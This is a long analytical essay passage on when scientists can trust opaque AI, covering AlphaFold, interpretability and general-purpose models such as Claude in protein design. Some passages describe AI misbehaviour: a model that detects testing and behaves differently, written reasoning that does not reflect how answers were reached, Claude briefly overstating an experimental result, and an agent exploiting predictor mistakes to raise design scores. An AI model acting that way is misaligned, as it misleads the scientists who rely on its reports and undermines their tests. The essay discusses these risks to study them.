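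Peters replied with the example of a neuroradiologist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to the plaques on the scan and citing her training and record. Explanation software can also highlight the parts of a scan that influenced a network's output, and developers can test whether the highlighting is accurate, for example by masking those parts and seeing whether the network's performance drops. He doesn't think reliability is enough by itself, and also wants validation by experts, continued monitoring, and explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the network does. He suggests that trust should come in degrees that depend on how much uncertainty remains.

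Peters is right that a demand for complete transparency would disqualify people as well as machines, but his comparison with the neuroradiologist is weaker. A colleague can look where she points and see whether there are plaques, and doctors know that plaques are connected with the disease. A highlighted patch shows where the network's output was sensitive to the image, but the reason for that sensitivity may or may not be medical. In the chest X-ray experiment, this kind of highlighting seemed to make doctors quicker to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

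Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, rejects Koskinen's requirement more directly and uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Scientists rely on it although nobody can explain what it learned in training. He thinks they are justified because trustworthy researchers have established by experiment that it is reliable in a given context. Scientists therefore still need trust, but in the testers rather than the system. At CASP, for instance, assessors can explain exactly how they compared each prediction with the experimental structure, and colleagues can blame them if they did it badly. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) make a similar distinction for the large models that scientists adapt to many tasks. They argue that scientists can rely on a model but can trust only people and organisations.

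This seems the better account of how scientists came to rely on AlphaFold, but AlphaFold is a favourable case because laboratories can measure a protein's shape, and deciding whether a prediction matches it takes few value judgements. Koskinen's worry applies more strongly to a predictor of harmful gene variants that makes more mistakes for people whose ancestry the databases cover poorly. Nobody decided that those patients should bear more of the errors, and testers can answer for the disparity only if someone thinks to compare the groups and has enough data to do so. Ortmann's qualification, "for a given context", brings back the reference-class problem, because a tester can vouch only for the cases she tested and others like them.

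Philosophers still disagree about whether "trust" is the right word. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) reports that Baron thinks sound inductive evidence can make it appropriate to trust an AI system that nobody can explain, while Fan thinks opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

### Comparing a network with an instrument or an expert

Scientists relied on things they didn't understand long before neural networks existed. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks too, but he argues that none of the familiar justifications applies to them.

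Developers usually establish a network's track record by testing it on cases held back from the same collection that supplied the training data. Many different networks can do equally well on such a test and then behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification. In many fields, extreme events are also far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test will miss some kinds. Because nobody can read the networks' rules, nobody can tell by inspecting them which of the networks that tested equally well will fail.

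A physical process connects an instrument such as a Geiger counter to what it measures, which is a better reason to rely on it than a track record. Radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas in a strong electric field, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting pulse. Such a process doesn't depend on anyone's theory being right, so seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes before they could properly explain refraction. No comparable physical process connects a protein in a cell to AlphaFold's output. Simulations lack such a connection too, but people know and can defend the mathematical principles a simulation applies, whereas they can't state the principles of a trained network.

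A physicist can justifiably accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word only because somebody has the proof and others can check it. With a neural network, nobody in the chain of people deferring to one another has the reasons for its output. According to Duede, local explanation methods don't supply those reasons, because they estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different. Human experts can give their reasons, so scientists don't have to guess them from how the experts would have answered other questions.

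Duede's criticism of the track record is strong when the record consists of test cases held back from one dataset. It is weaker against all the evidence for AlphaFold, which includes structures solved after the predictions, X-ray data that could have contradicted them, and deliberate searches for hard cases. Duede suggests that the new kind of justification may come from experimenting on networks the way scientists experiment on nature.

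His comparison is most useful for deciding how far to trust a system beyond the conditions in its track record. A mercury thermometer that works at 30 degrees will very probably work at 35, because the mercury expands for the same reason. A network that is accurate at 30 degrees may have learned a pattern that holds only up to the hottest day in its training data. Some AI weather models' errors on record-breaking days suggest that this can happen.

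### Whether an unexplained prediction can be scientific knowledge

Even if biologists may rely on AlphaFold, it is a further question whether its predictions belong to what science knows. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that can't all be true if nobody can access the principles behind AlphaFold's success:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
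2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human has any way of accessing it.

She supports the second claim with examples. Scientists know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of orbits. A good record of guessing future Nobel Prize discoveries would not give a guru knowledge of them. She also compares a bare success rate to a lottery. Someone holding one ticket in a million will almost certainly lose, but many philosophers deny that he knows he will.

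Zakharova gives up the third claim. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, she treats science as a social institution that can know things no individual knows. Something counts as knowledge in this sense if it can be stated as a claim, if there are procedures for filtering out errors, and if it contributes to further work. AlphaFold's predictions meet those conditions. She concludes that the folding principle AlphaFold has implicitly learned can also be part of scientific knowledge, although no one can read it.

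The argument is weakest in assuming that AlphaFold has learned such a principle. Zakharova grants this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether the system instead relies on shortcuts that differ from how proteins fold in nature. Some evidence points to shortcuts, including the experiments with altered drug pockets and fold-switching proteins. If AlphaFold has partly learned to recognize resemblances to known structures, there may be no general principle to know.

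Zakharova considers a weaker version of the second claim, in which a prediction could also qualify if it came from enough suitable data through a sound method for filtering out errors. She objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable. But a biologist deciding what to do next cares about exactly that reliability, for proteins like hers. Song (2026) likewise attributes the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions to their connections with other scientific products and communities, and doesn't think a match with an external object alone explains it.

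The lottery comparison identifies a real difference between kinds of evidence. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) apply a related idea to medicine. They argue that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false, and that a doctor who follows an opaque system doesn't meet this condition, even with good evidence that the system is reliable. A crystallographer, by contrast, has measurements from her own crystal that would probably have conflicted with a badly wrong structure, whereas someone who has only a 92% success rate would have had the same figure if this prediction had been one of the 8% that are wrong.

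Calling a prediction "knowledge" doesn't change its chance of being wrong, so it shouldn't change the biologist's next experiment. But the label can affect later researchers if it leads archives to mix predictions with measurements, because people would then train and test new systems on old systems' mistakes. This has already happened to some extent with classifications of gene variants.

### How much theory a network contains

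Some philosophers think machine learning differs from the rest of science because it needs no theory. Mieke Boon, for example, writes that developers don't have to feed any theory, mechanism or law into the process. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, replies that learning from examples always requires assumptions about which features of past cases will carry over to new ones. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any prior understanding of the subject, and finds it at five stages of a project. AlphaFold has examples of all five:

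| Stage | Prior understanding in AlphaFold |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | A protein's sequence largely determines its shape |
| Collecting data | Crystallographers' interpretations of their measurements fill the Protein Data Bank |
| Designing the model | Residues that touch tend to mutate together, and distances among three points must be consistent |
| Training | Agreement with experimental structures is the target |
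| Evaluating | Biologists decide which errors in a structure matter |

Andrews warns that researchers who try to work without theory hide their theoretical assumptions instead of removing them, and then mistake arbitrary choices or quirks in the data for discoveries. The network that could supposedly recognise criminals is a good example.

Knowing what went into a network doesn't tell anyone everything it learned in training. Andrews can therefore be right that AlphaFold rests on theory while Duede is right that its learned rules are unreadable. That theory also helps a biologist choose a reference class. People designed AlphaFold to use a protein's relatives, so she can predict trouble with a protein that has few. If a network's developers had built in less knowledge of the subject, she would have fewer such clues and need more tests.

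### Pursuing a hypothesis before accepting it

Scientists can avoid much of this dispute if they use AlphaFold only to suggest ideas, because its opacity then does no harm. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means judging it worth working on. Pursuit needs much less evidence. Drawing on other work by Duede, Peters makes the related point that scientists don't usually care where an idea came from, because they evaluate it afterwards by other means.

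Pursuing a prediction requires less confidence than accepting it, because less time is lost if it is wrong. Suppose the biologist can alter one residue in the predicted pocket and find out within two weeks whether a drug still binds, and that a good lead would save her six months of searching. The experiment is worth doing if the prediction has more than about an 8% chance of being right, since two weeks is about 8% of six months. Building two years of work on the predicted shape without growing a crystal makes sense only if the shape has at least a 75% chance of being right. A prediction between those figures is worth pursuing but not yet worth accepting.

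Many structural biologists describe their work this way. Terwilliger and colleagues called AlphaFold's predictions "valuable hypotheses" in the title of their study, and recommended experiments to confirm the details. Updike's roundworm experiments and crystallographers' molecular replacement both start from a predicted shape and use it in an experiment that could show it to be wrong.

Zakharova observes that most scientists take AlphaFold's structures at face value. In drug discovery, chemists may use a predicted structure to generate candidate molecules and then test only the molecules, never the structure itself. Success is some evidence that the predicted pocket has the right shape, and failure is some evidence that it doesn't, but a molecule can work or fail for other reasons.

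Sometimes it is reasonable to rely on a predicted protein structure for a particular purpose even if its general accuracy is unproven. In Rockefeller University's interview *AI could accelerate drug discovery but only if we can trust it*, Jiankun Lyu describes using AlphaFold 2's structures in a program that searches for molecules that bind to a protein. For the drug targets his team tested, the predicted structures worked as well as experimental ones. This supports using predicted structures to search for molecules that bind to similar targets, but it doesn't establish the exact position of every side chain.

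Treating predictions as hypotheses works only if someone tests them, and rejected candidates usually go untested. If a system scores a molecule as useless, the laboratory drops it and never finds out whether the score was wrong. In breast screening, a low score can mean that only one radiologist reads the mammogram and the woman has no further tests. Acting on such a score in effect accepts the prediction, so it needs stronger evidence than a hypothesis would.

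Users also cannot count on noticing a bad hypothesis by looking at it. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) discusses superficially plausible errors in fields from protein folding to climate modelling. AlphaFold 3's spurious helices are an example.

### What interpretability could add

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal values to find out what it has learned. Their findings could help people judge whether to rely on the network by showing which features of a case it depends on, and so which reference class to use. They could also expose a shortcut, such as sorting photographs by their background, before it causes a failure.

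When Duede wrote in 2022, the common methods highlighted the parts of one input that affected one output. Since then, researchers have increasingly used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's internal values as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, will match something a person can recognise. In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University used the method on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They found features that respond to binding sites, structural patterns and functional domains, although nobody had labelled these in the training data. The features also pointed to probable omissions in a protein database. The same year, the Arc Institute and its collaborators reported similar findings for Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA. Some of its features mark the boundaries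 between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others mark stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

These findings are evidence that the models have learned real biology, which makes pure memorisation a less likely explanation of their success. They are much weaker evidence that any single output is correct. A model can represent a binding site correctly and still predict the wrong effect for a mutation there. Neither study was designed to measure whether people who could see the features would catch more of the model's wrong predictions.

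AlphaFold includes a small network that reads the model's internal values and produces pLDDT, a score that helps users tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Biologists can use this score without understanding what the network detects, because researchers have compared it with thousands of experimental structures. An explanation in terms of binding sites or gene boundaries would need a similar test before it deserved as much trust.

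Such a test would be fairly simple. Suppose a laboratory has 200 predictions with high confidence scores, and a team uses the model's internal features to flag 30 of them as suspicious. Experiments then show that 20 of the 200 are wrong. Flagging at random would catch about three of the errors and leave an error rate of about 10% among the other 170. If the team caught 12, the rate among the rest would be under 5%, and biologists would have a reason beyond the confidence scores to rely on those predictions.

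## How does trust in a specialised system differ from trust in a general-purpose model?

By late 2026 the biologist can take her protein to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, instead of AlphaFold. She can't judge Claude's answer by AlphaFold's record at CASP, or by Claude's own record in programming or mathematics. Test results for a narrow system accumulate because they all concern the same task, whereas a general-purpose model needs separate evidence for each task, and often for each new version.

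### The two compared

| | AlphaFold 2 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn a sequence into coordinates | Almost anything a user can put in writing |
| Measure of error | Distance from the experimental structure | Different for each task, and missing for many |
| Confidence | pLDDT, trained on measured errors | Words, or a percentage written as text |
| Versions | A program that anyone can download and keep | A new one every few months |
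| Training data | Public structures up to April 2018 | Closed to outside inspection |
| Reasons for an answer | None | An argument in prose |

Researchers have measured how pLDDT scores relate to error, but nobody has measured how often Claude is wrong when it writes that it is "fairly confident". The biologist could collect 100 answers that contain the phrase and count how many are right, but the count would apply only to questions of that kind. For example, Claude might be wrong in 10% of such answers about well-known enzymes and 50% of those about obscure membrane proteins. A percentage that Claude writes in its answer has the same problem until somebody tests it.

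Her count could also go out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new versions in November. They share one underlying model, but Fable has biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A laboratory using one version may therefore be unable to repeat what a colleague did with the other. Narrow systems change too, as the mammography software did between versions 1.7 and 2.1, but researchers could run both versions on the same X-rays and compare the scores.

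A general-purpose model can also produce an argument for its answer, but the argument may have little to do with how the model reached it. In a study described by Quanta Magazine (2026), openly available reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, and between 30% and 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answers. A biologist who finds such an argument convincing may be responding to how well it is written.

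A general-purpose model can give an argument containing claims that a user can check. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude analysed a chemical sample from a laboratory's raw data. Claude suggested that four peaks came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which should make such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done that experiment independently. Given the new data, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. A specialised system such as AlphaFold can neither propose an experiment nor confidently overstate its result in writing.

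Finally, a general-purpose model may detect that it is being tested. AlphaFold works from a protein's sequence and related sequences, which don't distinguish a CASP target from a biologist's own protein. A model working as an agent reads its instructions and the surrounding files, which may make the test obvious. If it then behaves differently, the test results are a poor guide to ordinary use, however many cases the test includes. Testers can reduce the problem by mixing test cases into ordinary work.

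### Folding proteins without AlphaFold

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how well general-purpose models predict protein structures without help from narrow ones. It tested 12 coding agents (general-purpose models that write and run their own programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent received the sequences of CASP16 targets and had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom. The rules barred the agents from using any other neural network, so they couldn't run AlphaFold. The agents were tested both with and without access to databases of sequences and known structures.

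The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS (CASP's accuracy score, out of 100) of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. A structure that scores 24 is too inaccurate to design a drug from. That score could mean, for example, that 5% of a protein's residues are within 1 ångström of their true positions, 10% within 2, 26% within 4 and 55% within 8.

With access to the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close template among the known structures. When the search found no template, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. The scores are impressive for programs written under a time limit, and Zheng's team concludes that people have greatly underestimated coding agents. But the biologist can get a prediction from AlphaFold 3 in minutes, and its advantage over the agents is greatest when she has no similar structure to start from.

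The agents also had no good way to tell which of their attempts was better. They could score a structure with Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or with a force field, a set of equations for the forces between atoms. These physics-based scores barely beat chance at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being good enough, independently of the other, someone who could always recognise the better one would end up with a good structure 84% of the time. Choosing at random would give a good structure 60% of the time. Using a score that picks correctly 55% of the time when only one attempt is good would raise that to just 62%, so making a second attempt would barely help.

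CASP16 took place in 2024, and laboratories have since published many of the structures, so this was not a blind test. The companies could have trained their models on the answers, deliberately or not. Fable 5.2's low score without databases suggests that it could not reproduce the coordinates from memory, but outsiders have no list of the training data to check.

### Recall or generalisation

A model may do well on a protein because it has memorised data about that protein, or because it has learned patterns that also hold for others. Only the patterns help with a protein that nobody has studied.

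*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) looked for such patterns in 22 language models. Each model predicted the next amino acid from the beginning of a protein, then did the same for a shuffled copy. Shuffling keeps the mix of amino acids but destroys their order, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the model has learned about real sequences. The 668 test proteins came from 167 families of unknown function, none with a solved structure or more than three papers, so the models could hardly have learned about them from the scientific literature.

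Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. The table compares this difference with those of other models, including two protein language models, which learn only from sequences.

| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein language model) | 33 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein language model) | 28 |
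| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT, Gemini and open-weight models | Below 3 |

The latest Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as protein language models do. Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on sequence databases. This is probably right, but inferring it took an experiment, whereas anyone can look up what AlphaFold was trained on. The jump from 15 to 45 points between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also shows how quickly test results can become outdated when a new version is released.

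With Leo Tianlai Chen, Tu then tried 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None had an earlier relative that shared half or more of its sequence. The latest Claude models could still predict them, which rules out memory of those exact proteins. The models may have drawn on more distant relatives. A model that copied from a remembered relative with 45% of the same residues would be right about 45% of the time. Drawing on relatives is a useful ability, and AlphaFold relies on them too.

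But a model can capture what protein sequences look like without predicting well how they fold. Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in Tu's test but scored only 24.1 on structures without databases. Conversely, the GPT-6 models in Tu's test showed almost no knowledge of sequences. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6 models design proteins with reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets.

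In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Ouyang argues for the claim in the title. Ouyang tested whether Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins the way a human expert would, and monitored its written reasoning for signs of memorisation. Monitoring can catch a model that names the protein and recites its known fold, but it is weaker at ruling memory out, because a model can use what it remembers without writing it down. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5.1, the version tested.

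Ouyang's conclusion and Tu's results are compatible. A model that has learned patterns from a vast number of sequences can apply them to a new protein without working out its shape by reasoning. Zheng's results are also consistent with this, since the agents' accuracy depended heavily on finding a template.

Developers can also train a language model to fold proteins directly. *Calpha* feeds the internal values of Qwen, an open general-purpose model, into a specialised folding module. Its average TM-score on CASP16 was 0.635, compared with 0.469 for copying the nearest known structure, so it does more than copy. But SimpleFold-3B, the narrow system that supplied the module, scored higher by itself. *RumiFold* (2026) does the folding inside the language model and reached 0.714, slightly above SimpleFold's scores in the same comparison. Researchers can test the structures from Calpha and RumiFold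 the same way they test AlphaFold's. But RumiFold also answers written questions about what a protein does, and its folding scores are not evidence that those answers are right.

### Claude's protein-binder campaign

A general-purpose model can also run narrow systems instead of competing with them. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design protein binders. The models worked for 24 or 48 hours at a time from a prompt of about 16,000 words. They researched each target, decided where a binder should attach, installed open-source design programs, scored the candidates with narrow structure predictors and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs. Nobody at Anthropic changed the designs. Two outside laboratories made and tested them without knowing which model had produced each design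 or how that model had ranked it.

Claude produced binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results; a 16th clumped together and gave none. Of its 1,320 designs for those 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical for such campaigns, although that figure comes from a different mix of targets. Success ranged from 72 of 90 designs for the receptor TREM2 to none of 90 for maltose-binding protein (MBP), a bacterial protein with a smooth surface.

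The laboratory evidence is strong for what it covers. The two laboratories used different methods and agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Anthropic chose its rule for combining their results only after seeing them, so it could have picked a favourable one, but one laboratory's results alone give almost the same total, 336. Many designs were variants of one another. When only the best-ranked version of each basic shape is counted, 200 of 809 bound, or 25%.

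The campaign measured binding, but nobody has solved the structure of any of these designs attached to its target, so the predicted arrangements remain untested. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, says Anthropic chose the targets from Adaptyv's earlier competitions, hackathons and benchmark set. On the six targets with comparable results, Claude had a higher hit rate than the competition entries on four and about the same rate on two. However, its reading list included published results for four of the six.

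### Who or what deserves the credit

Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits ESMFold2, a new structure predictor that Claude used to score its candidates. Wilke relies on an analysis by the protein designer Brandon Frenz, who notes that the prompt told Claude to use ESMFold2. Frenz estimates that Claude used perhaps 100 times as much computing as necessary, so someone running the tools directly could get similar binders for under $200 instead of $20,000.

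Shanehsazzadeh's own data give Wilke's explanation some support. Before the campaign, Anthropic compared predictors on 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 were known to bind. It scored each predictor's ranking by average precision, which is the share of designs that bind, counted from the top of the ranking down to each binder and averaged over all the binders. If two of four designs bind, and they rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. ESMFold2 scored 0.61 and its faster version 0.62, against 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. Combining both ESMFold2 versions with Protenix v2 gave 0.66, and the prompt told Claude to rank mainly by that combination. Wilke wonders whether the prompt's writers just got lucky, since AlphaFold 3's licence ruled it out, but this comparison suggests that they had evidence for their choice.

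Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, gives more credit to the prompt, which contains practical knowledge that perhaps a couple of thousand people have. Horsman thinks the new development is that a person without this expertise can run the specialised models through ordinary language.

The campaign doesn't show how much Claude and the tools each contributed, because Anthropic did not run the same tools without Claude or give them to human experts with the same budget. A fixed script that generated candidates, scored them with the same predictors and kept the best 30 would have been an easy comparison to run. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* sets out 76 design tasks with both human baselines and baselines that use no language model, which is the kind of comparison needed here.

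### Where trust rests when Claude runs the tools

Two laboratories measured whether the 1,320 designs bind, so nobody has to trust Claude or the predictors about that. But a scientist who runs the same procedure on a new target and can test only a few designs does have to trust the ranking.

Claude's ranking was useful, since 49% of the designs it put first bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in those rankings. Its average precision was 0.48, against 0.35 for a random order. But the predictors' combined score, recalculated after the campaign, reached 0.52, and Claude's order followed that score closely. There is no sign that Claude's own judgement improved the ranking, so the case for testing the top designs first rests on the narrow predictors.

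Those predictors were much worse at predicting that a whole target would fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical design scored 0.68 to 0.70 for MBP and the two other least successful targets, and 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound. A scientist could not have used a score of 0.70 to tell whether to expect dozens of binders or none.

Using an agent adds the risk that it will run a predictor differently from the people who tested it, in which case the score's record no longer applies. Claude chose its own settings and which section of each target to model, so Shanehsazzadeh warns that scores from different campaigns may not be comparable. Anthropic had to rescore all the designs under one procedure before analysing them.

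General-purpose agents now also modify specialised tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model rewrote more than 30 open-source biology models to run about four times as fast on average. Evidence that an original model is reliable applies to its faster version only if both give the same predictions and confidence scores, and somebody has to check this for each model.

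### Ways to make general-purpose models more trustworthy

One proposal is to start with predictions that take little compute and commit more resources to a candidate each time it passes a test, ending with expensive experiments. Horsman expects the best systems to learn when to simulate, when to search the literature, when to ask a person and when to run an experiment. Claude's campaign followed a simple version of this, running each predictor once to screen candidates and five times to rank those that passed, before laboratories tested the designs. The laboratories tested 1,230 designs in the three main campaigns. Testing only the top five in each ranking would have taken 205 tests and still found a binder for 13 of the 14 targets for which the laboratories found any.

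Escalation fails when an early step rejects good candidates, because nobody tests them afterwards. For latent GDF-8, a protein complex involved in muscle growth, many designs scored close to zero when they were later rescored because the predictors mostly failed to model the target, yet 14 of the 60 designs bound. A laboratory using the same cutoff for every target could have discarded working binders, so laboratories should also test a few rejected candidates chosen at random.

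Laboratories can also test a model on samples whose answers they already know. The prompt told Claude to confirm that it could identify known binders of each target by their scores before relying on the scoring method. In the chemistry example, Claude had to decode an undocumented file format, and it checked its decoding by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans.

Known failures matter as much as known successes when testing a model. Suppose a laboratory hides 20 known binders and 20 known non-binders in a list, and the model approves 18 of the binders and 12 of the non-binders. It has approved 90% of the binders but also 60% of the non-binders, so approval is only 1.5 times as common for a binder as for a non-binder. If 10% of new candidates bind, the model's approval raises a candidate's chance of binding to just 14%. The results for the known samples also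 can't have been in the model's training data. Unpublished failures are ideal, and most laboratories have plenty. Anthropic has released all its results, including the failures, which helps other researchers but means that later models may train on them.

A more ambitious idea is to build predictors with no stake in the outcome. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without goals of its own, partly as a check on AI agents. The same reasoning applies within a single laboratory. If a developer rewards an agent when its designs are approved and also has it estimate their chance of success, training may favour estimates that are too high. A separate predictor rewarded only for accuracy would not have that bias.

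Narrow structure predictors already nearly fit this description, but the binder campaign shows that fitting it isn't enough. Claude kept revising its candidates to raise their scores, so some of the final designs scored highly because of the predictors' mistakes. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs with seven predictors not used in the ranking score, average precision was 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the three that were used. Seven predictors might do better than three anyway. Still, a laboratory would do well to withhold at least one good predictor from the agent until the designs are final.

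### Whether narrow systems are safer to trust

Narrow systems are safer in one respect, because their mistakes can affect less. The worst thing AlphaFold can produce is a wrong structure with a high confidence score. It has no instructions to misread and no goal to pursue in ways nobody wanted. During the binder campaigns, Claude could spend up to $50,000 on computing in a single session and had connections to the internet, Slack, Google Drive and Gmail. A scientist who relies on such an agent is trusting its conduct as well as its answers.

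Specialised systems usually give no arguments for their answers, but this protects users from misplaced trust less than it seems. In the Cologne experiment, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions that came with no argument.

Users can also rely on a narrow system in cases where that isn't justified. Hospitals switched on Epic's sepsis alarm without first testing it on their own patients, and the A-Lab team treated predicted crystals as new materials. In both cases the software did one fixed task, and people drew conclusions that its tests did not support. A narrow system rarely warns users when this happens. AlphaFold predicts a helix for 4E-BP2 with high confidence even when the biologist is studying the unbound protein, which has no fixed shape.

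A general-purpose model might do better there, because it can read the literature on 4E-BP2 and warn her. She can ask for warnings without proof that they are reliable, since a false one would waste an hour in the library and a correct one could save her two years. But the absence of a warning should not reassure her unless someone has shown that the model usually spots such problems.
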